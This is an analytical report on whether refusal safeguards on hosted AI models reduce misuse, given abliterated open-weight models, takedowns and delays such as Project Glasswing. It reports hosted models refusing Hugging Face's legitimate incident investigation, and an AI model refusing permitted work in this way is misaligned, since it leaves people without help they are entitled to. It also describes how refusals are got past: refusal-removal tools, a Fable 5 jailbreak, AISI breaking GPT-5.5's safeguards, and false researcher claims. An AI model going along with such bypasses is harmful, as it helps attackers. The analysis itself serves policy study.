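In the early 1960s, household gas in Britain contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and it accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide. By 1975 suicide by gas had almost disappeared, and the annual number of suicides had fallen from 5,714 to 3,693, as Clark and Mayhew (1988) report in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*. Over the same years, suicides kept rising in most other European countries.

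These figures give a rough estimate of how many people switched to another method. Gas accounted for 40 per cent of the 5,714 deaths, or about 2,290. The total fell by about 2,020, so deaths by other methods rose by only about 270, or roughly one for every eight or nine gas deaths that no longer happened. Some of that increase may have been unrelated to gas.

*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell among men and women of every age group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. A better economy doesn't explain the fall, because unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971 while suicide fell (Kreitman and Platt, 1984, *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*). Suicide by methods other than gas had a correlation of 0.88 with unemployment between 1955 and 1980.

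The effect looked smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands, which also changed their gas. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that a coincidental rise in suicide by other methods hid the benefit there. A sceptic could read that rise as displacement, with people switching to other methods. The case for England and Wales is strong, but it doesn't show that people elsewhere won't switch.

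### Displacement in crime

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades because critics of crime prevention often say that offenders just go elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some check for displacement. Those 102 contained more than 570 separate checks, and two reviewers examined each one independently, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*.

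The reviewers saw signs of displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27% they saw the opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell in places or forms that the measure hadn't targeted. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, when crime moved to another area, less crime moved on average than was prevented, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

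The 26% is a share of checks, not of offenders, so we can't infer from it that about a quarter of the people blocked by a hosted model will switch to a local one. Switching models most resembles what criminologists call tactical displacement, where someone commits the same crime by another method. The reviewers checked for this only 49 times and found it in 22% of those checks. Nearly half of all the checks were for crime moving to another place.

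Research on who switches may be more useful than the averages. People who commit crimes for a living, or to pay for an addiction, are more likely to look for another opportunity, while opportunists are more likely to stop. Offenders also prefer methods they already know. Even highly motivated ones need time to learn a new method, so they commit fewer crimes in the meantime. But offenders who want money don't always switch. When Sweden introduced new identity checks for people cashing cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to other likely crimes.

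### How far the comparison holds

The gas research is good evidence for one part of the friction argument. Other means of suicide remained available, but most people didn't turn to them, even for so serious an act. So the existence of models stripped of refusal training doesn't prove that people will use them.

But the parallel is weaker for plans that take a long time. A person in a short crisis may never return to the idea once the nearest means is gone, while someone who spends months preparing a fraud or an attack has plenty of time to find another model.

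Switching chatbots also takes much less learning than moving to an unfamiliar town does for a burglar, who has to learn its streets. The user can type the same question into a similar box. If familiarity predicts displacement for software as well as it does for burglary, blocked users should try another account or another hosted model before anything they have to install. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed the first.

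Displacement to a local model is also hard to detect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that crime studies may undercount displacement because offenders can move to places with no data, or to crimes that victims rarely report. Similarly, a fall in harmful requests to hosted models could mean that people gave up or moved to local ones.

### A thousand would-be misusers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on displacement. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a hosted model if it had no safeguards, and the safeguards block 900 of them.

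Suppose safeguards block 900 of 1,000 people who seek help with misuse, and the other 100 proceed. If 20% of the blocked people turn to a local model and half of those get useful help from it, another 90 proceed, for a total of 190. If 80% turn to a local model and 90% of those succeed, another 648 proceed, for a total of 748. That is almost four times as many people, although the safeguards blocked the same number in both cases.

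In general, if *N* people want to misuse the model, *b* is the share blocked, *d* the share of blocked people who switch and *s* the share of switchers who succeed, the number who proceed is

*N* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *d* × *s*)

The table shows what happens when the provider changes the share it blocks:

| Share blocked | 20% switch, half succeed | 80% switch, 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 370 | 804 |
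| 90% | 190 | 748 |
| 99% | 109 | 723 |
| 100% | 100 | 720 |

When few blocked people switch to an open-weight model, raising the share blocked from 90% to 99% is very worthwhile because it stops another 81 people. When most switch and succeed, the same improvement stops only 25, and 720 would still proceed even with perfect safeguards. A company can measure the share it blocks, and much published safeguard testing does this. Nobody has good figures for the share of blocked people who switch or the share of those who then succeed, and both matter more than the share blocked.

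The model treats everyone alike, but people who switch to a local model are probably more skilled and committed than those who don't, so they are also more likely to succeed. The model also counts people rather than harm. Someone who proceeds with a weaker local model may get worse help than the hosted model would have given, and someone who gives up on AI may still go ahead with a search engine.

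### Friction is falling

The main objection to relying on friction is that much of it is temporary. NPR reports that one free tool for removing refusals needs only two lines of instructions, and quotes Noam Schwartz of Alice as saying that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can run it. The laptop claim applies to small models, since the most capable ones need servers. The supply of models with refusals already removed is also growing. The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new ones on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026.

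Users also don't have to install a stripped model if a service runs it for them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that in September 2026 a company called Abliteration.ai began offering modified versions of GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models through a web browser. The company said it wanted to help defenders imitate attackers and was working on preventing violent uses, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Using such a service takes about as much skill as using ChatGPT, so the research on familiarity suggests that it will attract many more blocked users than a downloadable file would.

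Image tools give some idea of how people behave when there is almost no friction. The non-profit AI Forensics put an image-editing tool on Hugging Face that recorded requests without producing any pictures. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the tool received 1,081 submissions within a week, 73% of them sexual, although nothing labelled it as an adult tool. Most of the sexual requests asked it to undress the person in a photograph. These users only had to upload a picture, so the test can't show how many would have installed software to get the same result.

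Easy access doesn't guarantee that a model will be useful, however. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied how cybercriminals were adopting AI and found that it mostly helped people who could already program, for instance by checking their code for errors. Unskilled criminals got little from AI programming tools compared with the ready-made attack scripts they already had. AI had made more difference to bot farming and to writing the messages that begin a fraud.

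This weakens both sides' claims about unskilled hackers. If they gain little from AI, few will bother to switch to a local model when a hosted one refuses them. But the refusal also prevents little harm, because they can go back to their scripts. Friction prevents the most harm among people whom a model would help a lot but who wouldn't make much effort to get that help. Better models should make this group larger, because they can do more for someone who knows less.

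### Taking down stripped models

Companies that distribute models can restore some friction. Hugging Face's content policy bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Clear violations are subject to immediate action, according to the May 2026 version archived at ConductAtlas, *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. But the policy doesn't ban models just for having their refusals removed, since such models aren't necessarily designed for attacks.

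In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had marketed it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that a month later the same creator still offered another stripped version of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. He claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, and he also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Other creators' models also remained, some of them openly marketed for attacks. The makers of one said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware.

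Hugging Face didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others. If the decision depended on the description, a creator can get around the rule by deleting a few words, and the stripped model will work just as well under a neutral name. Tech Against Terrorism found the same weakness in refusals, as models often complied when the user claimed to be a researcher.

A stricter rule would also affect people who use these models for legitimate security work. GitHub, which hosts software code, allows material useful for both research and attacks because it considers publication good for security overall. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict access to disrupt an ongoing attack. That approach suits a program used in one campaign better than a model stripped of its refusals, which thousands of people may be using for different purposes that the host can't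 see.

Takedowns can also push models onto other sites. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organised to save the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. According to NPR, the developer of the tool for removing refusals is already working to keep it available if hosting sites take down models whose refusals have been removed.

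Still, a casual user who searches the most popular site and finds nothing may stop, unlike a committed group that saves copies. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everyone is a different matter. The 1,000-person model supports him. If 80% switch and takedowns cut the share of switchers who succeed from 90% to 60%, the number who proceed falls from 748 to 532, a far larger drop than perfect refusals would achieve. Removing one model won't do that, because Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 stripped models in July and a takedown matters only if the user can't easily find another.

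### Which tools terrorists choose

Researchers on terrorism disagree about whether stripped models will appeal to terrorists. The sceptics include Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), who argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that terrorists usually choose tools that are cheap, reliable, easy to get and easy to adapt. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA made bomb timers from a Swiss gadget that reminded drivers when their parking would run out. More recently, while politicians warned of cyberterrorism, terrorists used knives and vehicles. According to the paper, nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

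The executive director of Tech Against Terrorism replied in July 2026, agreeing with nearly all of this but drawing the opposite conclusion. He argues that a stripped model on private hardware is itself cheap, simple and easy to adapt. It also requires no account and leaves no records with a provider, and no company can withdraw it. If terrorists prefer tools like that, then by the sceptics' own criteria people should worry more about stripped models.

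His description doesn't fit any one model well. The stripped models that are cheap and private are much less capable than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which need expensive servers. He accepts that Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer but calls this a matter of logistics, which a service could solve by running the model for its customers. Those customers would lose the privacy he counts among the attractions. A terrorist therefore has to give up some capability, simplicity or privacy, though less with each new generation of small models.

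Glazzard and colleagues accept that AI models are cheap and widely available. Their doubts are mostly about how much the models add. They say the models speed up research on a target, but that terrorists could already do this research online, and that making a chemical or biological weapon still takes a great deal of skill. They also note that nobody has tested the lists of criteria they use to explain terrorists' choices.

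The evidence on whether terrorists use generative AI is mixed. Glazzard and colleagues cite an unpublished paper by Thomas Hegghammer, who observed that jihadists didn't appear to be using it and suggested they had no operational need for it. Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram contradict this, at least for one group. Kozlowskyj (2025), in *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools*, writes that Islamic State increasingly relies on such tools but worries about anonymity. That worry could lead its members to use local models or to avoid AI altogether.

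If the sceptics are right that terrorists stick to familiar tools, refusals on hosted models become more valuable, because these people will mostly try ChatGPT or something like it, and many won't look further when it refuses. CSIS also expects terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on widely available commercial and open-source tools. But models with their refusals removed may become familiar too, as parking timers did once enough bomb-makers had used them, and refusals on hosted models would then stop fewer people.

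### The skilled and the determined

Friction has the least effect on people with skills, money and a strong reason to continue. The Stack reports that when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's security team investigate the July attack, the team ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers to go through more than 17,000 log entries. A state intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group could also run a model on its own servers. Setting up a server is a small part of such a group's work, and only one member has to know how to do it.

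Safeguards against common harms may be useful even if the most capable people get past them. If they stop 700 of 1,000 small-time fraudsters, hundreds of victims may keep their money. If one successful attempt could kill thousands of people, the attackers' skill matters more than the number of attempts.

Suppose that 1,000 people are trying to cause a catastrophe, but only ten have the skill and persistence to have any chance. If each of the ten has an independent 5% chance of succeeding with a capable model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If friction then stops 800 of the 990 who had no chance and one of the ten who did, the number of people trying falls by 80%, but the chance of a catastrophe falls only to about 37%.

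If all 1,000 people had the same small chance of success, stopping 80% of them would reduce the risk a great deal. The benefit of friction therefore depends on whether it stops the people who could have succeeded. It may stop more of them than in the example, because running a server and growing a virus are different skills. A trained biologist who has only used chatbots could be dangerous and still give up after a refusal, but a group with both skills would not give up.

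The weight this deserves depends on how likely such catastrophes are. Broekaret and Clarke, who studied innovation by Islamic State, find that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as propaganda and planning. Glazzard and colleagues warn that preparing for hypothetical disasters takes money and attention from the attacks that terrorists actually carry out. Safeguards that mainly stop careless and unskilled people are well suited to preventing many of those attacks, but are a poor defence against a small, competent group that needs to succeed only once.

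## Delay: what the extra months are worth

A skilled and determined group can get past friction, but it still has to wait if no open-weight model is good enough for what it plans. Defenders can use this wait, which AISI calls preparation time, to repair whatever the group would attack. The extra months help only if defenders finish the repairs before a good enough open-weight model comes out.

### Where the idea comes from

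Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why such a wait should exist. Chips and training methods keep improving, so the cost of training a model to any given level falls and more developers can afford it. The companies that spend the most use the same improvements to train better models than any before. A dangerous capability should therefore appear first at a few rich companies, which can look for it and warn others before it spreads.

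*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, assumes that AI capabilities will spread and examines how to reduce the harm. Society can discourage people from misusing a capability, block the harm when they try, or limit the damage afterwards. For attacks on hospital computers, that could mean prosecuting hackers, fixing the flaws they would use and keeping backups of patients' records.

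Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. The buffer begins when someone first demonstrates a capability at the frontier and ends when that capability is widely available. Toner wants governments to spend that time building defences instead of trying to stop the capability's spread permanently.

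Safeguards on a hosted model delay misuse only while they hold, so they need to last until an open-weight model catches up. Some fail sooner than that. AISI's experts, for example, got past GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking in six hours. In the spring of 2026, when no open-weight model was nearly as good at hacking, an equally skilled attacker could probably have used GPT-5.5 to hack, at least until OpenAI changed its safeguards.

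### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of relying on refusals to keep it from attackers. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model only to chosen organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. At the end of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, so the defenders had about 20 weeks. Their results are good evidence of how much a delay is worth, but they don't show that refusal training can produce one.

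Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. It keeps a public ledger of these findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the totals for May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) give later ones:

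| Date | Open-source findings | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 |
| Early November | 37,966 | 217 |

When GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the findings. That percentage makes the result look worse than it was, because most findings had never reached a maintainer. By May, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 findings and confirmed 1,726 as real. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed about 6% of those. Anthropic counts fixes for 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported, or about 14%.

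The ledger also misses some fixes, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then has to find the repair itself. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. Those fixes may well outnumber the ones in the ledger, but outsiders can't count them.

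Even so, the work was slow. From late May to early September, the ledger gained about seven fixes a week. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to deal with the reports they already had in May. Over the next two months, the ledger gained only 15 fixes, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings.

After the model finds a flaw, people have to do most of the remaining work. Someone reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report, and then a maintainer designs a repair. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. They were also getting reports from other researchers. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70 (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Linus Torvalds,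 who created Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

Mythos Preview's own severity ratings don't help much in deciding what to fix first. Help Net Security describes 27 published flaws, eight of which the model had rated critical. After independent scoring and review by maintainers, only one of the eight remained critical. In one case, the model had missed that an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

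Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic tool called Claude Security fixed more than 2,100 flaws. They didn't need volunteers to accept a report from a stranger. They used Opus 4.7, which is less capable than Mythos Preview, so their repairs didn't depend on keeping the best model away from attackers. More staff for open-source projects might have improved security more in those 20 weeks than a better model did.

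Some unfixed flaws matter very little. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that researchers traced 1,061 flaws published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on only 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate for all flaws. But the rate could rise, because an attacker with GLM-5.3 may be able to exploit flaws that were too much trouble before.

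### From a fix to an installed fix

Users are protected only once they install the fix. Anthropic doesn't say how many had, but it says that it often takes a long time after a patch is written for most users to install it. Microsoft published a patch two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, but many British hospitals hadn't installed it, and the attack forced some to cancel appointments and turn away ambulances.

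Researchers conventionally give a maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish its details. If a patch comes sooner, they wait about 45 days after it so users can install it. A flaw reported on the first day of Glasswing would have reached the 90-day limit in early July, almost eight weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A flaw reported on 22 May would have reached it on 20 August. For flaws reported in June or later, the 90-day limit fell after the weights came out.

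Anthropic says high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But the average can include only flaws already patched, so in May it would have left out the flaws that take longest to patch.

A simple model shows how these times combine. Suppose a maintainer takes *p* weeks to write a fix, and half of the users who still need it install it every *h* weeks. If an open-weight model can exploit the flaw *L* weeks after its discovery, the share of users still exposed at that point is

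2^(−(*L* − *p*)/*h*)

With 20 weeks between discovery and the open-weight model, the share is:

| | Half install every 4 weeks | Half install every 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fix takes 2 weeks | 4% | 35% |
| Fix takes 13 weeks | 30% | 67% |

A week saved in writing the fix helps as much as a week added to the lag, because only the difference between *L* and *p* matters. Defenders can shorten the time fixes take, but they have little influence over when a Chinese company publishes its next model.

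The model leaves out equipment that rarely gets updated. In an interview for Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo points to old networked cameras, door controls and heating systems. Their owners often don't know what they have installed and seldom patch it. Extra months won't protect such equipment unless someone replaces it or disconnects it from the internet.

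Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox, GLM-5.3 turned one published fix into a working attack in 12 hours. Attackers are getting faster even without such models. According to Joos, among flaws known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier. Attackers had exploited about 23% of these flaws by the day of disclosure, so even installing a fix immediately would have been too late to prevent the first attacks.

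### Why biological defences need longer

Twenty weeks is a reasonable time to patch a program, but not to develop a vaccine. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December. This was exceptionally fast because governments spent billions and researchers had already worked for years on related viruses and on the technology behind the vaccines. Most of the world's population had to wait until 2021 or later for a dose.

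Other defences don't depend on knowing which virus an attacker will use. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen, and governments can require these checks. But such a law takes time to pass, and an attacker can look for a supplier in a country without one.

Biological defenders have the advantage of being able to start earlier. Software defenders used Mythos Preview to find the flaws they had to fix, so much of their work couldn't begin before the model existed. A government can store masks, improve ventilation and monitor sewage for new viruses without waiting for any AI model. If it starts early enough, it can have years to prepare even when open-weight models lag hosted ones by only a few months, but it probably won't finish in time if it waits for a hosted model to demonstrate the danger.

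A few months' delay would still be useful, because nobody could use the capability without safeguards in that time. But if the danger persists once it arrives, the delay helps little unless someone uses the time to build a defence.

### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two hosted models, a stronger restriction than a company's own safeguards. Four days later, Z.ai released an open-weight model.

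| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards |
| 12 June | The government orders Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to both models |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The government lets about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions on both models |

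The order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Trump administration later lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). This report uses CAISI's release date for GLM-5.2; Sivesind puts the release three days earlier.

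Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company said the method amounted to asking the model to read a program's code and fix any flaws, and that other public models could do the same. According to Sivesind, White House adviser David Sacks blamed Anthropic for declining to fix the problem.

Many commentators concluded that restricting American models was pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had come to a similar view. He infers from the joint warning they had just issued about AI-assisted attacks that they no longer think governments can keep these capabilities from malicious users. Sivesind writes that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding flaws.

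The evidence for that match is weak. It comes mainly from a test by the security company Semgrep of one kind of flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% and Claude Code scored 32% to 37%, but the comparison did not include Mythos. In broader tests, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as hosted models from November 2025 to February 2026. The first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview was GLM-5.3, more than two months later.

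The order also can't have prompted Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes far longer than four days. The restriction lasted less than three weeks, so we can't infer from it what a long one would do.

The episode is better evidence about which models a government can restrict. The US government could cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide within hours because an American company controlled the servers that held the weights. It had no such power over a Chinese model that people had already downloaded. The suspension may also have helped Z.ai. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes it as an opening for Chinese companies, since customers had begun to worry about relying on American AI.

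Defenders had less time than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected. In May, he said they had perhaps six to 12 months before similar capabilities became widely available to attackers. Sivesind says GLM-5.2 ended that period in less than six weeks. If GLM-5.3 is the better match, the period lasted nearly four months, about two thirds of Amodei's lowest estimate.

### When restrictions slow the defenders

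Defenders also couldn't use Mythos 5 while it was offline. The security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who helped design American export controls, have both argued that restricting American models does not stop the spread of similar models and leaves defenders in the United States at a disadvantage.

Refusals can also delay defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating the July break-in, American hosted models declined to help, and it switched to GLM-5.2. An attacker might have sent the same malicious code with the same question, so a cautious classifier could be expected to make this mistake. But it happened during an attack, when the delay could do the most damage.

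Developers of hosted models can reduce this problem by checking who their users are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals work without some of the safeguards. But a company has to join before it needs help, and many victims of attacks are small organisations with no security staff to apply. Glasswing has the same limitation. It grew to roughly 200 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, which already had some of the best security teams.

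More than 70 companies have signed a letter defending open weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), Z.ai and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI make a detailed case for using open weights in defence. Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines, adapt it to their systems and keep sensitive data in-house, and no provider can cut them off in the middle of an investigation. The framework adds that open weights make society safer overall only if defences improve faster than the models do and faster than attackers get hold of them. The slow repairs after Glasswing suggest that this condition does not yet hold for open-source software.

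Anthropic agrees that defenders need capable models but, according to Kumari, differs over what should happen before developers release the weights. It wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and developers to put safeguards around those with advanced hacking skills. Both companies have a commercial interest in their positions.

The Hugging Face case supports having open-weight models available today, when hosted models often refuse legitimate security work, but it is weaker evidence against delaying their release. The company needed a model that would not refuse this work, and GLM-5.2 was already some months behind the best hosted models. A rule that delayed only the most dangerous open-weight models by a few months would still have left the company with a usable one.

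### What could make the wait longer

A developer that hosts its models can give defenders more time to prepare by giving them a new model before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview two months before it released Fable 5. This approach doesn't require any open-weight developer to agree, and other companies have less to copy while the model is private. However, honest users also have to wait for access.

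All the other measures depend on people who build, publish or host open-weight models.

**Testing before release.** A developer can always test its own model, and a government institute can test it if the developer provides access or a law requires it. In the United States, providing access is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets companies give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, but by the start of July the government had not published how it would test the models, according to Sivesind. CAISI published its results for GLM-5.3 on 17 September, more than two weeks after the weights came out, which was too late to affect the release, though the findings could still warn defenders.

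Testing delays the release of a dangerous model only if someone is prepared to act on a bad result. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers open a model further only as they show it is safe. Safety institutes and other experts would set the thresholds, and governments would put them into practice. *Beyond the Binary* also describes the main obstacle, which is that one company can freely publish a model another would consider too dangerous. A strict rule in one country therefore delays a capability only until a developer elsewhere reaches it.

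Only the developer can hold back a model's weights, though a government could order it to. When Z.ai announced its two-week hold on GLM-5.3, it also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. According to Axios, the company said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in total, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high severity.

Anthropic says maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, not counting the time users need to install the patch. In the example above, adding two weeks to the lag would reduce the share of exposed users from 67% to 59% in the slowest case, and from 30% to 21% when users install fixes faster. This is a real benefit for a short delay. A three-month hold would protect far more users, but Z.ai would lose much of its lead over other open-weight developers.

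Tse and colleagues propose common rules for developers that sort models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of green models, should release yellow models in stages or only to approved users, and should not release red models at all. Before choosing a zone, a developer should run worst-case tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

The framework makes the decision to publish depend partly on how well society can withstand the harm. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish in March and acceptable in December, after defenders have fixed the flaws it can exploit. This turns the argument for preparation time into a rule for developers. But Tse and colleagues do not say how to measure society's defences, and a company that wants to publish can easily take an optimistic view of them.

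The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the hosted frontier. That makes sense when a weaker model adds little to what people can already do. But the best hosted models have safeguards, and some are open only to approved users, so a model well behind them can still be the most capable one that criminals can run without supervision. The framework's fixed limits for dangers such as biological weapons should catch some of these cases if developers apply them honestly. However, the framework is voluntary, and Z.ai is the only model developer that helped write it.

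**Duties on hosting companies.** Sites such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope distribute weights, and other companies run open-weight models for customers. Governments could require both to check who their customers are, and could require companies that run models to watch for misuse. Tse and colleagues consider distribution sites the natural place for such controls, because users no longer go through the developer to use the model. But they note that altered copies uploaded by others often lack the original conditions of use. The duties would also apply only in countries that adopted them.

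None of these measures can recall a model that people already have. The framework allows a developer to move a published model into the red zone, but states that the release can't be reversed. If Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, it could delete the files from its own pages, and Hugging Face could remove the stripped versions other people had made. But anyone with a copy on a private server could keep using it and send it to others.
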